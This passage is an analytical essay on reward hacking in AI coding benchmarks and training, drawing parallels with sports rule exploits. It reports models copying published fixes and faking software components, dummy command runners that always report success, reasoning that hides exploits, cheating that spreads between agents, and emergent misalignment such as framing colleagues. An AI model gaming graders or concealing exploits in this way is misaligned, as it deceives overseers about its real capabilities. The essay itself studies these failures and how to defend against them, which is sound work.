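In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how much scores on Pro rose because models could look up the answers. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own models. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and judged that in 63% of the successful ones the model had retrieved the fix, mostly from the public web. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than a point.

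Opus 4.8 copied fixes on about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could evidently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without copying. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar proportion. One model had copied answers on 351 tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them when the researchers blocked GitHub. Counting every copied answer as a failure would therefore understate what a model can do.

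By July 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation of Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so faulty tasks made up a growing share of the remaining failures.

The repaired version came out in October. Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks that AI auditors had flagged. They corrected task descriptions and barely changed the tests. For each corrected description, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its answer wrote a solution from the new description. The correction went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

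Dan and colleagues also moved grading out of the environment where the agent had been working. The new grader applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project, and the agent can reach nothing on the internet except its own model. This exposed another trick, in which some agents that could not download a software component made a fake version of it. Their work passed in the old environment but failed in the fresh copy.

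The best system now scores 99.4%. But in November Rajan had an AI model look for wrong solutions to 100 of the repaired tasks that the tests would still accept, and it succeeded on 23. One of these solutions was mostly a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. The repair had discarded 33 tasks for weak tests but added almost no new tests, so any weak test that the auditors missed stayed in use.

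Rajan's attacker was trying to cheat, while most systems on a leaderboard are trying to solve the task at least some of the time, so this result does not mean that 23% of the leading scores are false. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, Rajan checked 1,344 passing solutions from five leading models and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. That is a minimum, because the checks would have missed some errors.

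| Version | Published | Next serious fault reported | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | Unfair tests, August 2024 | 10 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Answers in project history, September 2025 | 13 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | Answers in project history, 2025 | 4 months at most |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | October 2026 | Tests that accept wrong fixes, November 2026 | About 1 month |

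The intervals are much shorter than the median for the sports rules tallied earlier, which was more than four years. Auditors can now use AI models to examine hundreds of tasks in a few days, so they quickly find faults that would once have gone unnoticed for years. The shorter intervals therefore do not show that each version was worse than the last.

### A fresh search after each repair

SWE-bench's maintainers usually learned of a fault after someone had exploited it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead searched for faults in advance with an AI auditor called BenchJack. BenchJack reads a benchmark's code, looks for known types of flaw and builds an exploit designed to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official process and can use only information and actions available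 to a model during the test.

From past incidents, Wang and colleagues drew up eight types of flaw:

1. The contestant and the grader share an environment.
2. The answers are within the contestant's reach.
3. The grader runs code that the contestant supplied.
4. Text in an answer can sway an AI judge.
5. The grader matches words or phrases too loosely.
6. The scoring leaves part of the task unchecked.
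7. The grader trusts results that the contestant could have altered.
8. The contestant has powers it does not need, such as full internet access.

A May 2026 study using BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks. BenchJack's exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and a single benchmark-wide flaw could be enough for a high score. The most common ways to get a high score were to exploit an environment shared with the grader and to alter results that the grader relied on. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the grader accepted test results from an environment that the submitted code could change.

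Wang and colleagues then had an AI coding agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack again:

| Benchmarks | Original exploit after one repair | New exploits after one repair | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, OSWorld | Near zero | Rate cut by more than half | 0% |
| AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro | Near zero | Rate cut by more than half | Under 10% |
| Six others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench | Near zero in almost every case | Rate not cut by half | Not attempted |

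The second search showed that most of the problem remained on six of the ten benchmarks. A maintainer who reran only the original exploit would have concluded that almost every repair had worked.

The four benchmarks that improved had better designs to begin with. Wang and colleagues credit strong isolation of the contestant's environment, scoring that always gives the same result for the same work, and graders that read results in a fixed format. When the contestant can alter the grader's surroundings, a repair blocks one alteration and leaves many others possible. Moving the grader out of the contestant's reach blocks them all, including those nobody has thought of. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "design choices to be undone", which patches to the code cannot fix.

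Separation does not fix faulty tests or stop a model from reproducing answers it memorized in training. SWE-bench Pro V2 grades in a fresh copy, but its tests still accept some wrong solutions.

The zeros for WebArena and OSWorld mean that BenchJack found no further exploits, but some may still exist. The same coding tool ran both the attacks and the repairs, so both may have missed the same flaws. A benchmark with a low exploit rate may also reject correct solutions. Most of the AI-written tests that Rajan examined rejected a correct solution, so repaired benchmarks also need to be checked for this problem.

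### Chatbot Arena's private entries

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote, so its main weakness was not in a grader's code. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better response. The site turns these votes into ratings like those in chess.

Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large developers had been privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. The practice exploited the site's rules without breaking them.

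Publishing only the best result rewards luck, which is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical models, and chance alone makes their ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 20 points above the true one. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes, and it can raise a model several places in the ranking where ratings are close.

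Singh and colleagues also found that the votes and questions were unevenly distributed. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received about 30%. Developers can train their models on this data to suit the tastes of the site's visitors. In one experiment, such training improved results on similar questions by up to 112%.

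LMArena, which runs the site, replied that every developer was free to test several versions and that the paper contained factual errors. It also objected to the paper's simulation of the selection effect, arguing that versions of a model can differ in quality and that picking the best one is not cheating. This is a fair point if the developer then releases that version, but Meta did not. The Llama 4 model that reached second place was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version the public could download ranked 32nd when the site added it.

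After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena changed its policy to require clearer labelling of such versions. After the paper appeared, it stated openly that private testing was allowed and began treating the scores of heavily tested models as provisional until enough new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had wanted more, including a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing poor scores.

Collecting new votes is a good way to correct for luck, but it does not help when developers have tuned a model to please voters, because new voters will probably like the same things.

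### How widely cheating rates differ

If every model exploited a benchmark's flaws equally often, the flaws would raise all the scores and might leave the ranking much the same. Recent measurements show that models differ enormously. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives current models the same 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat:

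| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and two models from the same company are almost 55 points apart. The rates depend on both the tasks and the wording of the instructions. Jain notes that in Cursor's tests, the model tried to cheat more often when it was told to keep working without stopping.

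Such differences can change a ranking. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark covering nine programming languages. Composer 2.5 came ninth with 79.2% when the answers were reachable, but last with 71.6% when they were sealed off.

More capable models do not always cheat more. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each cheated in fewer than one in ten of Gray Swan's runs. However, NIST, the US standards agency, cites research in which more capable models generally cheated more, and in Jain's figures the newer Opus models gained more than Opus 4.6 when they could reach the answers.

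### Repairing, replacing or retiring a benchmark

Repair keeps a benchmark's name and most of its tasks, which can make the scores look more comparable than they are. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the evaluator Epoch AI, reports that an upgrade to Epoch's testing software in February 2026 raised scores significantly, although the models were the same. The page's main graph now leaves out results from before the upgrade. SWE-bench also warns that scores from the first and second versions of its standard testing agent are not necessarily comparable. The athletics federation also had to decide whether to keep old results, and it deleted the records set with rough-tailed javelins.

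A replacement benchmark can be designed to avoid the flaws of older ones. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) introduce a test of whether agents can find and fix security weaknesses. They planted new weaknesses in real software, so there is no published fix for a model to reproduce from its training data or look up. They published only 100 of the 250 tasks and kept the rest private. If developers tune their models to the public tasks, the gap between public and private scores should widen. The average gap was 2.7 points at the launch in November, which gives later users a baseline.

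A drawback of private tasks is that outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro by studying its public set. A replacement benchmark also has no track record, and it can have the same flaws as the one it replaces, as SWE-bench Pro did with the history leak.

Retiring a benchmark ends misleading comparisons only if everyone stops using it. OpenAI and Vals AI have dropped SWE-bench Verified, but Epoch AI still runs it, labeled "Flawed", without internet access and with later project history removed. The SWE-bench website still lists it on the front page beside the same team's newer benchmarks. OpenAI also gave up on SWE-bench Pro without recommending a successor, as The Decoder pointed out, which left developers with no agreed replacement.

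A benchmark can also be worth keeping after the best models have nearly mastered it. Dan and colleagues argue that the repaired Pro is still useful for comparing costs and for comparing cheaper systems, which score between 87% and 97%. They propose using it as a routine check on new products, since a failure on a task that every recent system solves suggests something has broken.

Benchmark maintainers can restore some comparability by regrading a model's old answers, if they kept them. Sport has no equivalent, because Seppo Räty can't repeat his 1991 throw with a smooth javelin. Rajan regraded old solutions to eight DeepSWE tasks with new tests, which rejected 31 of the 437 that had previously passed. Regrading works when a repair changes only the grader. If the repair rewrites the task or removes internet access, the old models have to attempt it again, and their developers may have withdrawn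 them.

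## How athletes under a rulebook differ from a model in training

Some differences between sport and AI training affect which of sport's repairs a developer can copy, so they matter more than whether officials can regrade old results.

Sport and AI training can be compared because both reward a written measure and get whatever behavior raises it. Skalse and colleagues' theorems on hackable rewards apply to both people and programs. But athletes know what their sport is for and have careers to lose, whereas a training procedure responds only to the reward.

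### Many rivals or one policy

In sport, many rivals with different bodies, budgets and engineers look for exploits, but each gets few chances to try one. In training, a single policy may make millions of attempts, though these resemble one another because they come from the same network. Nobody has to think of the exploit first, because training also reinforces accidental behavior that raises the reward.

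Training also builds on each success. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on simulated regulations, they gave other search methods the same number of attempts. One method showed the model the growing list of repairs without training it, and matched 43% of the real amendments, compared with 61% for training. On the simulated rules for social media, training reached a best score about 25 times as high. Rivals in sport similarly build on successes by copying them, as shoemakers did after Nike's Vaporfly, but this takes months or years.

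A model's search for exploits can still be shallower than a Formula One team's search for loopholes. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied programming tasks with exploitable graders. They designed one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them. Both models found one anyway, by replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. Yet in unfamiliar settings the models often tried one trick and stopped. In a maze task, they seldom looked for the file containing the reward function, although they exploited it the few times they found it.

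### Who notices an exploit

Sport relies on rivals to report exploits. Mercedes's competitors complained about its engine before the first race because they expected to lose to it. A model that cheats in training has no rivals who lose by it, so nobody has the same motive to complain. But developers can keep a record of every attempt the model makes, and no governing body has such a record for its athletes.

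Much of that record is the reasoning that models write before answering, which can mislead. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four small models on coding tasks with an exploitable grader. An AI judge then read the reasoning that accompanied confirmed exploits, and judged that it hid the exploit or presented it as legitimate about 30% of the time for two of the models and nearly always for the other two. Running the code under a stricter grader was a better check, though Hu and colleagues built that grader to block three tricks they already knew.

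When AI agents work in a group, some may complain about cheating by others. Google DeepMind asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the trick spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents began auditing, boycotting or filing complaints, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) notes that they had no means of stopping the spread. Mercedes's rivals, by contrast, could complain to the FIA, which had the power to change the rule.

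### Unwritten norms and penalties

A spirit clause was enough to get Somerset expelled in 1979. *Optimized for Something other than Winning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that cricket benefits from leaving its spirit vague. It begins with a 2023 match in which the England batsman Jonny Bairstow stepped forward, thinking play had stopped, and Australia's wicketkeeper got him out by throwing the ball at the stumps. The laws allowed this, but the captains disagreed about whether the spirit of cricket did.

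According to the essay, players can optimise against a written rule much more easily than against a standard that people apply afterwards. People debate each new tactic. In cricket, players came to accept the switch hit, in which a batsman changes sides as the ball arrives. Lawmakers banned underarm bowling. Running out a batsman who leaves his ground before the ball is bowled remains legal but disreputable.

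Readers replied with examples from other sports. One described a yearly cycle in American football in which a team finds a trick, opponents complain and copy it, and the league changes the rule before the next season. Another said the history of Formula One was much the same, citing a Brabham car with a fan that sucked air from underneath it. This reader added that many fans think the FIA bans such ideas before rivals have had time to respond. A third pointed out that baseball writes the spirit of the game into its rules, as in the infield fly rule.

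A more basic objection was that a foul is whatever the referee calls, so a clever competitor will study the referee, and can study cricket's public in the same way. The reply was that a judge who rules after seeing the tactic has an advantage over one who must write the rule first. This advantage is real but has not been decisive in cricket. Australia's slow chase in 1999 and Sussex's use of bad light in 2009 both happened despite the spirit of cricket, and Australia kept Bairstow's wicket and won the match. Unwritten norms can also protect rule-breaking. Ice hockey penalises fighting, yet many players, coaches and fans regard it as part of the game.

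Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why such norms affect people. Almost every contract is incomplete, meaning it does not cover every situation. Its drafters cannot foresee everything, adding terms takes effort, and courts cannot verify some facts. Rewards are incomplete for similar reasons. In their example, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in its path. The robot knocks the vase over, because breaking it does not affect the reward. A person hired on the same terms walks round it, because law and custom supply the missing term, and she expects to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel guilty if she breaks it.

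Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI systems should learn to predict what a community would condemn and count it against an action. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right action can depend on the circumstances. For instance, a robot carrying boxes may be right to break a vase in its path if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients.

But a model can recognise a norm without following it. One model that Hu and colleagues trained could still identify the tricks as reward hacking, but it described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

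Yudelson and Ivanov in effect tested a spirit clause without a penalty by adding a notice, partway through training, that called manipulation of the evaluation "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". Exploits became less frequent for a while, then more frequent again. Hu and colleagues likewise found that prohibitions delayed and reduced exploits but did not prevent them. In both experiments, successful exploits still earned the reward, whereas Somerset lost the benefit of its exploit when the cricket board took away its quarter-final place. The nearest equivalent to that penalty in training is a judge that cuts the reward to zero, as Reflection's does.

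Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest weakening the reward for what is easy to measure, a remedy that needs no judge. Economists have shown that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them by test scores, because strong rewards for scores draw effort away from everything else. The skating union similarly weakened an incentive when it reduced the bonus for late jumps. Designers could reward a self-driving car less for speed, so that weaker signals about considerate driving have more influence.

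### The secret yacht formula

Another way to discourage exploits is to hide the rule, as IRC does. IRC is a handicap system for races between different kinds of yacht. Organisers multiply each boat's time by its rating, so a boat with a higher rating must finish further ahead to win. The RORC Rating Office's *2025 Annual Report to IRC Congress and World Sailing* (2025) calls IRC the most widely used rating system available, with certificates issued in 35 countries that year.

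IRC's administrators do not publish the formula. They believe secrecy stops designers from looking for loopholes and keeps existing boats competitive for longer, according to Scuttlebutt Sailing News' *More transparency for IRC Rule* (2024). The 2021 rule text, published by the Royal Ocean Racing Club, also includes a spirit clause and the administrators' right to adjust the rule.

Owners can request a trial certificate to learn how a new sail or keel would affect their rating. But two trials that differ only in sail area show how much the formula adjusts the rating for sail area. The IRC Rating Authority's *Trial Certificate Policy* therefore rules out any series of trials that varies one measurement in small steps, and any request to work backwards from a desired rating. It normally allows six trials a year for an existing boat and 25 for a design office. Even if the formula were a weighted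 sum of 30 measurements plus a constant, a design office would need 31 trials to work it out from trials alone.

The drawback of secrecy is that owners who doubt a rating cannot check the calculation. Scuttlebutt Sailing News' *Would you trust your boat's handicap to these men?* (2013) explains that only a technical committee sees its finer points. The administrators have tried to compensate. By 1991 the yearbook of the Channel Handicap System, IRC's predecessor, included instructions for querying one's own or a competitor's rating, according to the RORC Rating Office's timeline (2024). In 2024 the administrators opened every boat's measurements to the public. This makes errors easier to find, but it also gives designers data they could use to try to estimate the formula. The claim that secrecy prevents exploits comes from the people who run IRC, and nobody has compared IRC with a similar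 system whose formula is public.

A reward is much harder to hide in training than in sport, because every scored attempt shows the model how the reward rates that attempt, like a free trial certificate. Wu and Tang's models made thousands of scored attempts before the exploit became dominant. Liu and colleagues let their model see the rules and scoring criteria but not how the simulator turned plans into outcomes, and it still found loopholes.

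Secrecy works better for held-out tests, because developers do not train on them and can limit how often they use them. CWE-bench keeps most of its tasks private for this reason. A held-out test still leaks a little information each time a developer uses its scores to choose the better of two models. Outsiders also have to trust the test's makers, much as yacht owners trust the technical committee.

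### When one exploit leads to other misconduct

Learning an exploit can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit graders on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated tests. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Telling the models during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although they still exploited it.

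Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described the available exploits in its instructions. They then measured misconduct in ten ways, including whether the model would frame a colleague at a trading firm to expand its own role. Models that had learned to exploit the tests behaved worse than models that had not. In other runs, the instructions said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Those models also exploited the tests, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that never learned to.

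Jose and Stastny also tried to teach this attitude in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then gave favorable answers about reward hacking, even when challenged. But after training on the exploitable tasks, it scored higher for misconduct (0.37 to 0.55 across four runs) than models trained without the documents (0.25 to 0.36 across five runs). A model's answers about exploits can therefore be a poor predictor of how learning them will change it.

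Other attempts to reproduce the spillover have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that most of their models learned to exploit the grader but that wider misconduct varied greatly. One small model misbehaved in 71% of trials that let it frame a colleague, but averaged about 15% across all tests. Yudelson and Ivanov found that their models carried exploits over to new tasks but showed almost no other misconduct. They suggest that varied training tasks may have taught the models a set of tricks without changing their general character. However, both models became broadly misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour.

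Changing the instructions may also hide some of the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad behaviour that the instructions described as acceptable. The models then passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled those instructions, even when the prompt meant the opposite. These models learned from examples rather than from a reward, and the effect was smaller when a model had written its own examples.

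Legalising a tactic is sport's nearest equivalent to changing a model's instructions, because players who use the tactic no longer show disregard for the rules. It is an open question whether exploiting one rule makes athletes more willing to break another. A badminton pair that serves into the net to get a better draw may be no more willing to dope afterwards. Researchers could study this by following players who had used a legal exploit and similar players who had never had the chance, and comparing how often each group later broke rules.

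### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid ran 17 experiments on whether cheating spreads from one AI agent to another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade code written to pass particular tests, so an agent that did this committed a breach and not merely an exploit. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label saying whether an automatic check had accepted it. The following results come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

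| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

The habit partly carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared.

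Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after a cheat was planted to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

How readily models copy a cheat depends on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But when Hu and colleagues gave agents ten pieces of code from a model that had learned to cheat, the older Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did.

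Exploits spread between rivals in sport too, as thick soles did, but athletes have a reason to drop a tactic once officials reject it. Swimmers stopped racing in polyurethane suits once FINA banned them, because wearing one would have led to disqualification. In Vaid's experiments, agents usually faced no penalty for a rejected cheat, and other agents could still learn from it how to pass the faulty test. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

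### Exploits worth keeping

A sport's governing body can also decide that an exploit improves the sport. At the 1968 Olympics, Dick Fosbury won the high jump by going over the bar backwards. The rules required only that jumpers take off from one foot, and foam landing areas made it safe to land on the back. The technique stayed legal, and almost every elite high jumper now uses it. Fosbury had still jumped over a high bar, and his rivals could learn his technique. Underarm bowling, by contrast, left the batsman with no good way to reply.

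An AI developer has less freedom to redefine success than the people involved in a sport. High jumping exists for those who take part and watch, so they can decide what counts as a good jump. But a hospital that wants correct diagnoses can't count a wrong one as a success just because it got a high score from the grader.

But some exploits are only shortcuts that the task's author didn't anticipate. When Yudelson and Ivanov asked for a new version of existing software, the models imported the original and wrapped it in a few lines of code, which most customers would prefer. On a data compression task, however, the models saved the uncompressed data in a separate file and returned a short string that would be useless to anyone who sent it elsewhere. A developer can ask whether the result would still work outside the grader, and whether the person who requested it would be satisfied after learning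 how the model produced it.

Copying a published fix is often the best way to repair a customer's software, but on SWE-bench Pro it made the score a worse measure of programming ability. A developer could therefore allow a shortcut in a product and block it in a test. If training will reward the shortcut, Jose and Stastny's results are a reason to permit it explicitly in the instructions. That case is not settled, because Yudelson and Ivanov's models showed no wider misconduct even when the instructions forbade the exploits that training rewarded.
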